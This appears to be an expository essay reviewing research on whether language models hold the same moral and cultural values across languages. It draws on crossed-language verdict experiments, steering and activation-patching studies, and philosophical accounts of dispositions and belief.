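### Late in the layers and late in the text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the layers. Once the last layers produce a token, the model adds it to the text and processes it from the first layer upwards when writing the next one. A word that the last layers produce early in the reasoning is therefore input to every layer by the time the model reaches its verdict.

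Suppose the middle layers represent the parents' demand identically in both languages, but the late layers produce "ultimatum" in English, which sounds hostile, and 条件 (condition) in Chinese, which sounds fairly reasonable. A few hundred tokens later, that word influences the model's verdict, and only the English response condemns the parents. The difference arose in the late layers when the model generated the word, early in the response. A researcher who compared the hidden states only at the verdict would find that they already differ in the middle layers, and might wrongly conclude that the wording did not contribute.

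If a model's verdict changes with the language it reasons in, the late layers aren't necessarily responsible. A model that reasons in Chinese processes Chinese text in all its layers at every step, so the weighing in the middle layers could differ at any step from what it would be in another language.

This complicates the late-output hypothesis for models that reason in writing. In the "ultimatum" example, the judgement is shared across languages at first, but it changes when the model puts part of it into words. The hypothesis is easy to test only when the model answers straight away.

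### Four combinations of English and Chinese

Li and colleagues varied the language of a dilemma and the language of the model's reasoning independently. They took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, judged every dilemma in all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language. The instructions set the reasoning language, for example by telling the model it is a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese.

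For each combination, the team calculated the blame rate, which is the share of stories in which the model blames the author. Here are some invented blame rates:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 40% | 33% |
| Chinese story | 37% | 30% |

The effect of the reasoning language is the average change from left to right, and the effect of the prompt language is the average change from top to bottom, in both cases ignoring the sign:

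effect of reasoning language = (|33 − 40| + |30 − 37|) ÷ 2 = 7 points

effect of prompt language = (|37 − 40| + |30 − 33|) ÷ 2 = 3 points

The real averages were close to these. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language shifted the blame rate by 7.2 points, and changing the prompt language shifted it by 3.5. On the Chinese stories, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3. When the team translated the Reddit stories with Google Translate instead of a language model, the shifts were 7.8 and 3.4, so the choice of translator doesn't explain the pattern.

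However, the paper's blame rates for each model don't reproduce the main averages. Applying the formula to these rates gives about 11 and 7 points for the Reddit stories, and about 6 and 2 for the Chinese ones. The reasoning language has the larger effect either way, but its effect may not be twice as large.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Changing the reasoning language moved Ernie's blame rate on the Reddit stories by more than 20 points, while changing either language moved Claude's by less than 3 points.

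The blame rate can shift only slightly even when many verdicts change. In the invented example, 40 of 100 English stories lead to blame. If translating them into Chinese turned 13 of those verdicts into acquittals and 10 acquittals into blame, the rate would fall by only 3 points even though 23 verdicts had changed. Something like this seems to have happened. Averaged over the nine models, changing either the prompt language or the reasoning language alone flipped about 18% of the verdicts on the Reddit stories. On the Chinese stories, changing the prompt language flipped 16% and changing the reasoning language flipped 13%.

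The language of the story and the language of the reasoning therefore affect about the same number of verdicts. Reasoning in Chinese tends to make the models more lenient, whereas changing the language of the story moves verdicts in both directions. Those changes largely cancel out, so blame rates alone understate the effect of the reading stage.

Many of the flips probably occurred on stories where the models had no firm verdict. Making both changes at once flipped only about 21% of the verdicts on the Reddit stories, but it should have flipped around a third if the two changes affected different stories. The same stories must therefore often be sensitive to either change. Li and colleagues ran each combination once and didn't compare the flips with those from a paraphrase in the same language, so it isn't clear how many are due to language.

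### Is it the reasoning or the instruction?

The instruction to reason in Chinese also tells the model to act as a native Chinese speaker. In one Reddit story, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. When everything was in English, a model blamed her for imposing a pointless rule on guests under great stress. When everything was in Chinese, it sided with her, partly on the grounds that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the story suggests the family is Chinese. The model may have got that idea from the language, from the identity it was told to adopt, or from both.

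Ernie's results suggest that the instruction matters by itself. When told to reason in English about Chinese stories from the Chinese set, Ernie never complied. It blamed the author in 43.6% of these stories, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The language of its reasoning can't explain this 12-point difference, because it didn't reason in English in either case. For the six models that nearly always followed the instruction, the effects of the reasoning language (5.2 points) and the prompt language (3.5 points) were closer together.

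In a small test with 30 stories, the team told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. This removed 12% to 33% of the flips. Claude's flip rate fell from 11.5% to 7.7%, a difference of about one story.

The length of the reasoning is another possible cause. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have reasoned less. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes a model that its developers trained to reason in Japanese about maths, code and logic. The model's moral and cultural judgements got worse on both Japanese tests and translated English ones, so the cause was probably a general loss of ability rather than anything specific to Japanese culture. The paper also cites conflicting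 earlier findings. One study reported that reasoning in the local language helps on cultural questions, and another that written reasoning hardly matters for judgements about safety.

### What changes when a verdict flips

To find out whether different reasoning leads to the different verdicts, Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of answers from eight models. In each pair, the same model judged the same story in the same language, once with English and once with Chinese reasoning. The verdict flipped in 19.3% of the pairs, and about two-thirds of those flips were from blame to no blame. The team then measured how similar the two texts in each pair were in meaning:

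| Pairs | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| All | 19.3% |
| The quarter with the most similar reasoning | 14.5% |
| Pairs with highly similar reasoning and explanations | 2.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that two mechanisms contribute to flips. Flips are rarer when the reasoning is similar, which suggests that the content of the reasoning contributes. But they never disappear, which is consistent with the conclusion that the step that turns the reasoning into a verdict also contributes.

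The 2.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. Instead, a model writes an explanation that justifies the verdict it has just given. Different verdicts therefore lead to different explanations, and selecting pairs with similar explanations mostly selects pairs with the same verdict.

The fall from 19.3% to 14.5% avoids this problem but is modest. Similarity in meaning may also be too crude a measure. Two texts about the parents' ultimatum would probably count as very similar if they discussed the pregnancy, the money and the paternity test at length and disagreed only in the last sentence. Many of the flips among "similar" pairs could come from such differences rather than from the final wording.

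The team also examined what the verdicts depended on. Five language models rated how much each story's author relied on considerations such as care, loyalty and authority. The team then fitted this formula to each model's verdicts:

log-odds of blame = baseline + sum of (weight × rating) over all considerations

The reasoning language mainly changed the baseline, which measures how severely a model judges before it weighs any considerations. The order of the weights stayed much the same in all four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues describe this as a drift in calibration without a drift in values. On this account, reasoning in Chinese makes a model more lenient but doesn't change which considerations it weighs most heavily.

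Farid and colleagues found much less stability when they fitted a similar formula in six languages. The considerations that predicted a model's decisions varied by language, and care was not a significant predictor in any of them. Some of their models were small and did poorly in Hindi and Arabic, which may account for some of the disagreement. The weights can also change considerably in size while their order stays the same. If loyalty counted twice as much in Chinese but remained in fourth place, the rank correlation would be unaffected.

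Li and colleagues warn that telling a model to reason in Chinese doesn't control its internal computation, so its middle layers may still lean towards English. Researchers have to change the hidden states to get closer to the source of the value difference.

### A vector that makes answers local

Most of these interventions concern culture rather than moral judgement. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the local knowledge but didn't use it when the prompt language was the only clue to the country.

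The team tested this with questions that have two possible answers, such as whether George or Sergey is the more common name "here". They asked the questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with and without a sentence like "I live in Turkey". Adding the country often raised the probability of the local answer by more than 10 percentage points. Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap. This suggests that the difference often arises while the model is processing the prompt and infers where the question is set.

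They then built a steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state for prompts without the country from the average for prompts with it. Adding this vector at a single layer of Gemma 2 9B made the answers more local. With vectors from Russian and Turkish prompts, the share of local answers rose from 55% to 74% for Russia and from 56% to 70% for Turkey. Naming the country in the prompt worked better, at 86% and 91%. Steering helped from around layer 19 to about layer 28. The paper describes this as "a relatively late layer", but the model has 42 layers, so much of this range is nearer the middle than the end.

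The most revealing vector was averaged over several cultures, excluding the one being tested. Without any Turkish data, it raised the share of local answers for Turkey to 68%, nearly as high as the Turkish vector did. It can't have supplied the names that are common in Turkey. It seems to have made the model rely more on the culture that goes with the prompt, which the model must already have identified. In the two-answer questions, the vector could also have just steered the model away from American answers, because one answer was always American. But the team found a similar improvement when every option came from a different country.

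Other groups have found cultural information across much of the network. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed country names from statements about 22 countries and trained probes to identify the country from the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B. The probes scored above 30% at every layer, compared with 4.5% for guessing, and did better in later layers. Using sparse autoencoders, the paper also found features for words such as "Indian" in early layers and for a country's food, institutions and politics in later layers.

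Khanuja and colleagues combined these features into a vector for each country and added it at all layers while the model wrote short texts. Two other language models compared the results with texts from prompts that simply named the country. They judged the steered texts more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with ties in the rest. The steered texts also contained rarer cultural details. Because the team steered every layer at once, the experiment doesn't show which stage matters most.

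### Why a late repair doesn't show a late cause

Veselovsky and colleagues' vector works when added at around layer 25, but the cultural differences may arise at a different layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a vector added at one layer can compensate for something that happened at another.

Suppose a final score above zero means the model condemns the parents. The English run ends at +1 and the Chinese run at −1, and the gap comes entirely from layer 5, where the two runs represented the parents' motives differently. Adding a vector worth 2 points to the Chinese run at layer 25 raises its final score to +1. The result would be the same if the gap had come from layer 24. The intervention therefore shows that layers after 25 respond to this direction, but it doesn't show which layer produced the gap.

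The same caution applies to political values. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports that steering sharply reduced the differences between languages on the Political Compass Test, and takes this to mean that the model's political behaviour depends less on the prompt language. That reasonably describes the steered model, but the differences could have arisen at any stage in the original one.

A failed intervention also doesn't reliably show where a difference begins. If a vector has no effect at layer 5, later layers may have overwritten it, or the direction that represents the value at layer 25 may represent something else at layer 5. Factual errors in late layers, such as "Ottawa" turning into "Toronto", were easier to diagnose because researchers knew the correct answer.

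### The same letter in both languages

A simpler way to test the late-output hypothesis is to have the model answer only "A" or "B" in both languages, so that its answer contains no Chinese phrase that could sound milder than its English counterpart. Differences that arise in the wording should then mostly disappear, and any that remain should come from an earlier stage.

Li and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, because the verdict was always "Y" or "N", whatever language the story and the reasoning were in. Around a fifth of the verdicts on the Reddit stories still changed when the story and the reasoning were both in a different language. Translating a finished verdict can't have caused these changes, since the letters were the same in every language. But the models wrote out their reasoning first, so an early choice of words could have influenced the letter, as in the example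 with "ultimatum".

Models also give different answers in different languages to multiple-choice questions that don't involve long reasoning. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) reports how three models answered 391 such questions about everyday life, asked in eight languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the languages was 0.31 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.58 for Gemma 2 27B. Telling the models which country the user came from helped only a little on average, and they sometimes still gave the answer typical of a country where people speak the prompt language. The questions were about customs rather than moral judgments.

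As with the order of the options in the Political Compass Test, however, a model might favour a particular letter in one language. Its answer would then combine two preferences:

log-odds of condemning the parents = preference for condemning them ± preference for the letter "A"

The sign is plus if "A" stands for condemning the parents and minus if "B" does. Suppose the preference for condemning them is +1 in both languages. In English the model has no preference between the letters, while in Chinese it has a preference of −2 for "A", meaning that it favours "B":

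| | "A" means the parents are wrong | "B" means the parents are wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chinese | −1 | +3 | +1 |

With only the first arrangement, the model would seem to condemn the parents in English and support them in Chinese, even though its judgement is the same. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged over both arrangements, so a preference for one position can't explain their results. Li and colleagues always used "Y" for blame, so some of their models might have written "N" more readily after Chinese reasoning, whatever their judgement, which could account for part of the apparent leniency.

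Llama 4's yes votes in the Italian version of the Swiss test could come from a similar preference that arises late in processing, in this case for the word "yes". But a tendency to agree that arises earlier would produce the same votes.

Differences between languages in forced choices therefore count against the simplest version of the late-output hypothesis, that only the wording of the verdict differs. They don't rule out a preference for certain letters or an effect of wording within the reasoning. The best test would ask for a single letter before any reasoning, and would repeat each question in each language with the letters swapped between the options.

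### Moving a verdict from one run to another

If differences remained in such a test, activation patching could show how early they exist. Take a story on which a model reliably condemns the parents in English and supports them in Chinese. The English prompt labels the options "1" (the parents are wrong) and "2" (the parents are right), while the Chinese prompt labels them "A" and "B". Researchers would copy the last token's hidden state from the Chinese run into the English run, one layer at a time, and look at the answer:

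| Answer of the English run after the patch | What the copied state contributed |
|---|---|
| "1" | nothing that changed the verdict |
| "2" | the Chinese run's verdict, without its label |
| "B" | the Chinese run's finished answer, including its label |

If copying a state from the middle layers produced "2", the two runs would already differ there in a way that affects the verdict, so the last layers could not be the source of the difference. If the answer instead changed directly from "1" to "B" near the end, the result would favour the late-output hypothesis.

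No one seems to have run this experiment on moral verdicts, but Veselovsky and colleagues ran it on their cultural questions in Gemma 2 9B. They copied states from translated prompts with lettered options into English prompts with numbered ones. Copying states from early layers had no effect, and copying them from late layers mostly made the model answer with the letter from the translated prompt. Between layers 23 and 30, copying made the model more likely to choose the local answer and give its number from the English prompt. The states therefore carried a cultural preference separately from the answer's label, well before the end of the network. The effect was weaker when the language was the only clue than when the prompt named the country. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, *YaPO* (2026) patched from prompts that named a country and found the strongest effect at a similar depth, in layer 15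 of 26.

The copied state may have contained something like "choose the Russian option" rather than the answer itself. The later layers would then have applied this to George and Sergey. In the moral case, a state that contained "be lenient" would also change the verdict without containing a judgement about these parents.

A control that Qian and Scherrer (2026) used in *Language Defaults Before Content* could separate the two. They took four-option reading questions that a model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the last token's state from the correct run into the wrong one. They also tried copying a state from a correct run on a different question. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the matching state raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. States from other questions never raised it above about 26%, which is roughly chance. So from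 the middle of the network, the state carried something specific to the question. The same control could be applied to the parents by copying in a state from an unrelated Chinese story. If the Chinese run contains a judgement about this case, the unrelated state should leave the verdict alone. If Chinese only makes the model more lenient, it should change the verdict as much as a state from the same story does.

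Qian and Scherrer's options had the same letters in both languages, so the copied state may have contained just the letter. Even so, the answer could be transferred as early as layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Resck and colleagues applied the logit lens to the chat version of the same model and found that answers typical of the prompt language's country became much more frequent only around layers 22 to 25. Agreement between languages also rose sharply at those layers, presumably because the lens found no stable answer before then. The cultural difference could therefore have arisen several layers earlier, in a form that the lens couldn't read. Resck and colleagues call for patching to settle when it arises.

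Patching the last token shows only that a difference exists by a certain layer. The difference may have arisen earlier, at the words of the story, and been carried forward to the last token. Testing this would mean swapping states at those words, which is difficult because an English story and its Chinese translation don't match token by token. Even within English, Liga and colleagues found that in more than a third of their original 73 pairs of moral prompts, the two versions had different numbers of tokens, so the patches after the changed word went to the wrong positions. They also found that the largest effect outside the attention heads came from a first-layer component that carried the identity of the changed word. This component was just as dominant in pairs unrelated to morality. A comparison between languages changes every word, so it would need non-moral stories as a control.

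To test the reasoning stage, researchers could translate the model's English reasoning about the parents into Chinese, remove the last sentence if it gives away the verdict, and insert the rest after the Chinese story as if the model had written it. If the model then condemned the parents, the content of its original Chinese reasoning would have made the difference. If it still supported them, the cause would have to be how it processed the story or how it got from the reasoning to the verdict.

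## Does a shared core mean the same dispositions in every language?

If a model uses the same concepts in all its languages, it may seem to follow that it also has the same values in all of them, and that only the wording of its verdict on the parents changes in Chinese. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model represents concepts in much the same way in every language.
2. Values such as fairness and respect for parents are among these concepts.
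3. The prompt language affects only how the model puts its judgement into words.
4. The model therefore has the same moral dispositions in every language.

A disposition here is a standing tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions.

The experiments support the claim about concepts well for simple words but less well for finer meanings. The claim about values is true in the sense that value vectors from one language usually work in another. But representing a value is different from holding it. A model that can write a persuasive speech for either side of the paternity test dispute must represent both respect for parents and a couple's independence, whichever it favours. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly treats internal representations and robust dispositions to act as separate requirements for a language model to have beliefs and desires.

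The argument depends mostly on the late-output hypothesis, the claim that language affects only the wording. If true, this hypothesis would nearly establish the conclusion by itself. Its strict form is doubtful, however, because verdicts in the crossed-language experiment changed with the language even though the answer options used the same letters in both languages.

### Same concepts, different rankings

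Suppose a manager must choose between hiring a cousin and hiring a better-qualified stranger. A model represents loyalty and fairness with the same two features in English and Chinese, and combines them in the same way:

support for the cousin = loyalty − fairness

The two versions of the story activate the features to different degrees:

| | Loyalty | Fairness | Support for the cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
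| English | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Chinese | 3 | 2 | +1 |

A sparse autoencoder would find both features active in both runs, and steering towards loyalty would work equally well in either language. But the model ranks fairness above loyalty in English and below it in Chinese, so it can use the same concepts in both languages and still weigh them differently. Researchers could find the difference by copying both features' activation values from the Chinese run into the English run, much as Bogdanov and Huang did with maths problems. The model would then choose the cousin.

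Even this result would not establish the cause. Chinese words for cousins specify how the cousin is related, so a translator may have made the relationship sound closer than it does in English. The model would then be responding to a slightly different story rather than ranking loyalty higher in general.

### The packed glass

Whether a model has the same dispositions in two languages also depends on what a disposition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the simplest account, on which an object is disposed to act in a certain way under certain conditions if and only if it would act that way under those conditions. On this account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break when struck.

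On this account, if a model would condemn the parents in English and support them in Chinese, that difference is part of its dispositions, whether the two runs diverge in layer 5 or in the last layer. Even if the late-output hypothesis is right about the mechanism, the model would still not have the same dispositions in every language.

Some philosophers also explain beliefs in terms of dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes an alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a football fan. A dispositionalist would say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points because he acts and would act accordingly, whatever is inside his head. A representationalist would say that he believes it only if he has an internal representation of that fact which plays the right role in his thinking. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the dispositionalist view to the desires of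 AI agents as well, and desires are closer to values than beliefs are.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to what someone believes if they keep quiet, like a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) therefore also counts dispositions to have certain experiences and draw certain conclusions. The nearest equivalent in a language model might be reasoning that the user doesn't see. If a model concluded in its Chinese reasoning that the parents were unfair and then defended them in its answer, it would partly fit the pattern of someone who condemns them. Schwitzgebel thinks his account has an advantage in such in-between cases, but *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) argues that his changes to dispositionalism don't succeed.

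The late-output hypothesis fits better with the idea that a disposition is the internal state behind the responses. The standard example is a fragile glass in packing material. It wouldn't break if struck, but many philosophers say it is still disposed to break, because the packing, which they call a masker, only blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breakage. Similarly, a judgement against the parents might be present in the middle layers of the Chinese run while the late layers keep it out of the answer.

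Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. This reply seems even stronger for language models, because the late layers are part of the network that people use, whereas anyone can take a glass out of its packing. If a manufacturer fused a protective film into the glass, it would be more natural to call the glass tough than fragile but masked.

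Masking is a better description of behavior that appears with some prompts and not others, such as refusals. Barmettler found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the short German questions about Swiss votes, but only 13% of them when it had the full context. Its safety training may have hidden preferences it already had, or the longer text may have given it reasons it lacked before.

A mimicker, the opposite of a masker, makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile, and a Hater of Styrofoam who tears the dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish would break if struck, but only because of him. A steering vector that makes a model condemn the parents in Chinese could likewise produce that response even if the model has no disposition to give it. To show that the late layers mask a judgement,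 researchers would have to remove whatever suppresses it, not add a push towards blame. If the layers do mask it, the Chinese verdicts should then match the English ones story by story, with blame in some and acquittal in others.

### One disposition that depends on the setting

A single disposition could also produce different responses in different languages. Someone who shakes hands in Berlin and bows in Tokyo may be following one rule, to greet people as they expect. A model might similarly use the prompt language as evidence about where a family lives or what the user expects.

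Suppose a model condemns the parents 80% of the time if it takes the family to be American and 40% of the time if it takes them to be Chinese. If the story doesn't mention a country, an English prompt makes the model 90% sure that the family is American, and a Chinese prompt makes it 90% sure that they are Chinese. It will then condemn the parents at these rates:

in English: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

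in Chinese: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%

The prompt can also state that the family lives in Boston and that the user wants advice by local standards. If the prompt language affected the answer only as evidence about the setting, it should no longer matter, and the rate should be 80% in both languages. An English story about a family in Chengdu should also get the verdict that a Chinese one would. If the model instead has a separate set of values for each language, much of the gap should remain.

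Another test would be to retrain the model, using only English examples, to judge families in Boston differently. If the model has one disposition for all languages, the new verdicts should also appear in Chinese. If they didn't, that would suggest separate sets of values but not prove it, since edits to facts can fail to spread even between languages that share some of the same stored knowledge.

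*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) comes close to the test with Boston. It varied the stated country and the prompt language and measured how individualist or collectivist three models' answers were. Stating a country in an English prompt shifted all three models' answers considerably, so the models can adjust to a culture without a change of language. GPT-5.4's answers changed with the stated country but not with the prompt language. When the prompt was in the user's native language, Claude's answers became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist.

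GPT-5.4's behaviour fits a single disposition that depends on the setting, with language being weak evidence of that setting. Claude and Gemini are harder to explain this way. Given the same kind of evidence about users, they shifted in opposite directions, so at least one of the shifts was probably a poor estimate of what those users value. The language shifts in the Swiss votes also didn't match the real divide between German and French speakers, though the test was small.

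A model can also pick up evidence about the user without acting on it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) used clues such as a user's mention of buying a thermometer from a French shop. A model may infer from this that the user is French and still not give temperatures in Celsius.

### Does an English lean bring anglophone values?

A model that applied the same values in every language might be applying the values of English speakers. In English-heavy models, shared concepts lie closer to English words, and some of those words have meanings shaped by English-speaking culture. *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* (2025) cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who traced how "fair" came to mean procedural fairness in English, a meaning she finds missing from other languages. If a model represents a complaint in another language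 close to "fair", its later layers might evaluate the complaint by whether everyone followed the rules. This closeness to English may also explain why Llama-2's middle layers favoured the wrong month for the start of the Japanese school year.

English-heavy training also leaves models with less knowledge of other cultures. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) argues that developers who only want better scores on tests that don't depend on language have little reason to add text in other languages. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on questions written natively in 11 language groups and found that models with strong multilingual performance can still have large gaps in cultural knowledge. A model that hasn't learned a local norm may apply an American one instead.

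But closeness to an English word only describes the direction of a hidden state. It doesn't determine which option the later layers will make more likely, and English text contains arguments for almost every moral position. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, point out that AI companies typically train on mostly English text and also employ American workers to rate the models' answers. Those ratings could teach a model American values even if its concepts didn't lean towards English.

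Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models reflect American opinion more than local opinion when the prompt is in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese. They used three Gemma 2 models and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Models tend to agree too much when asked directly for an opinion, so the team had each model imagine a survey of random people on a topic and write the responses. Another model labelled each response as for or against. The team then correlated the shares in favour with those in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which put the same questions to people in 92 countries.

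In English, all six models matched American opinion better than the opinion of native English-speaking countries as a group. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to American than to Dutch opinion. In Danish, three were closer to American than to Danish opinion. In Portuguese, none had an American bias.

The Portuguese result counts against a simple link between an English lean and American values. All six models presumably learned from far more English than Portuguese, so any effect of the lean should have appeared in Portuguese too. The English result is also hard to attribute to the lean, because closeness to English words can't explain why a model prefers American opinions to British ones. More likely explanations are the mixture of countries in the training text and the choice of people who rated the answers.

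However, the team didn't measure any model's English lean, so the study can't show whether models with a stronger lean have more American values. The imagined surveys also show which people a model associates with a Dutch prompt, and those people's values may differ from the ones it would apply in giving advice. The models' answers matched real opinion poorly everywhere, with correlations of about 0.4 at best. The strongest predictor of a good match was how consistently a model answered when asked about the same topic again. Skill in the language was a less reliable predictor. Greater skill went with a better match in all four languages for Gemma, but only in English for the OpenAI models, whose match in Dutch got worse as their skill improved.

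*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) compares answers to moral questionnaires across languages and concludes that models don't impose English norms on all their languages. Language had a significant effect on the answers overall, but the differences between English and other languages were not consistently large. This evidence is ambiguous, because the differences would also be small if English norms had spread to the other languages. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) suggests that newer models' stable answers across languages may reflect a Western bias that persists in all of them.

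A model can answer differently in Chinese without coming any closer to the values of Chinese speakers. In one set of results from the same paper, models rated purity as more important in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. Low purity ratings are part of the usual Western bias in language models, so a shift toward local values would have gone the other way.

### Answers without settled values

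All of this assumes that a model has settled dispositions. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give reason to doubt that in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B about the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, using ten slightly different wordings of the question. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

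The answers changed again when the models could write freely instead of choosing an option. On about a third of the statements, they mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement showed the reverse pattern, so this is more like a bias towards agreement in the multiple-choice format than random variation.

The models often picked an option only when instructed to. Without that instruction, two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 gave only one valid answer in total across all 62 statements. Forcing a choice might reveal a real preference, or it might produce an answer that reflects nothing in the model.

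If a model has no settled view of the parents, its English and Chinese verdicts don't reflect a disposition in either language. But Röttger and colleagues found that models gave the same answer to some statements however the question was worded, and they don't conclude that models have no values at all. They place models somewhere between a single stable character and a mixture of many, and recommend limiting claims about a model's values to a particular use.

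Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found more stability. They asked a range of models some 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared the answers across paraphrases, related questions and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent on all of these, though consistency varied greatly by topic. On a scale where 0 means no change and 0.46 a complete reversal, the largest Llama 3 model scored about 0 for related questions on women's rights and about 0.4 for those on euthanasia. Across topics it averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for people.

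The comparison with people favors the models, because Moore and colleagues used the probabilities that a model gave to each option but could record only a single choice from each person. Someone who is torn and picks at random will look very inconsistent, while a model that gives each option 50% every time will look perfectly consistent. A high consistency score can therefore reflect constant indecision rather than a stable value. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

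Röttger and colleagues thought that better-trained models might become more stable, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which answered consistently across the Swiss languages, fit that expectation. *Utility Engineering* (2025) went further and reported that language models develop coherent value systems. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that these preferences also held up in translations of the questions into seven languages.

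Trhlik and colleagues then put similar choices to five models as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, changed its rankings of countries most often. All five models became more favourable to poorer countries when writing a video script, a consistent shift that random answers would not produce. These results fit a disposition that depends on the setting better than they fit fixed values or no values, though the study varied only the task, not the language.

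Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence more strictly. A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it after that outcome is improved. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. Each series of seven passed only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time without written reasoning and 59% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54% and 74%. One small dip is enough to fail a series, so the scores make the preferences look more incoherent than they are. Even so, GPT-5.4 often failed this test despite giving almost the same votes in all four Swiss languages, so agreement between languages evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's preferences are coherent.

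Some other recent evidence for unstable values is weaker. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on a subjective task, predicting which emoji goes with a message, and reports that they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions when asked five times. But several emojis often suit the same message. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), highly capable models behaved coherently enough for the beliefs attributed to them to predict what they did, while early models often did not.

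The view that models have no settled values is therefore most convincing for older models and for contested questions, and the paternity test story may well raise such a question. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson accept that two incompatible accounts of a person's beliefs can sometimes explain their behaviour equally well, and that there is then no fact about which account is right. If a model's verdict on the parents changes with every paraphrase as well as with the language, there may be no fact about whether it holds the same view of them in English and Chinese.
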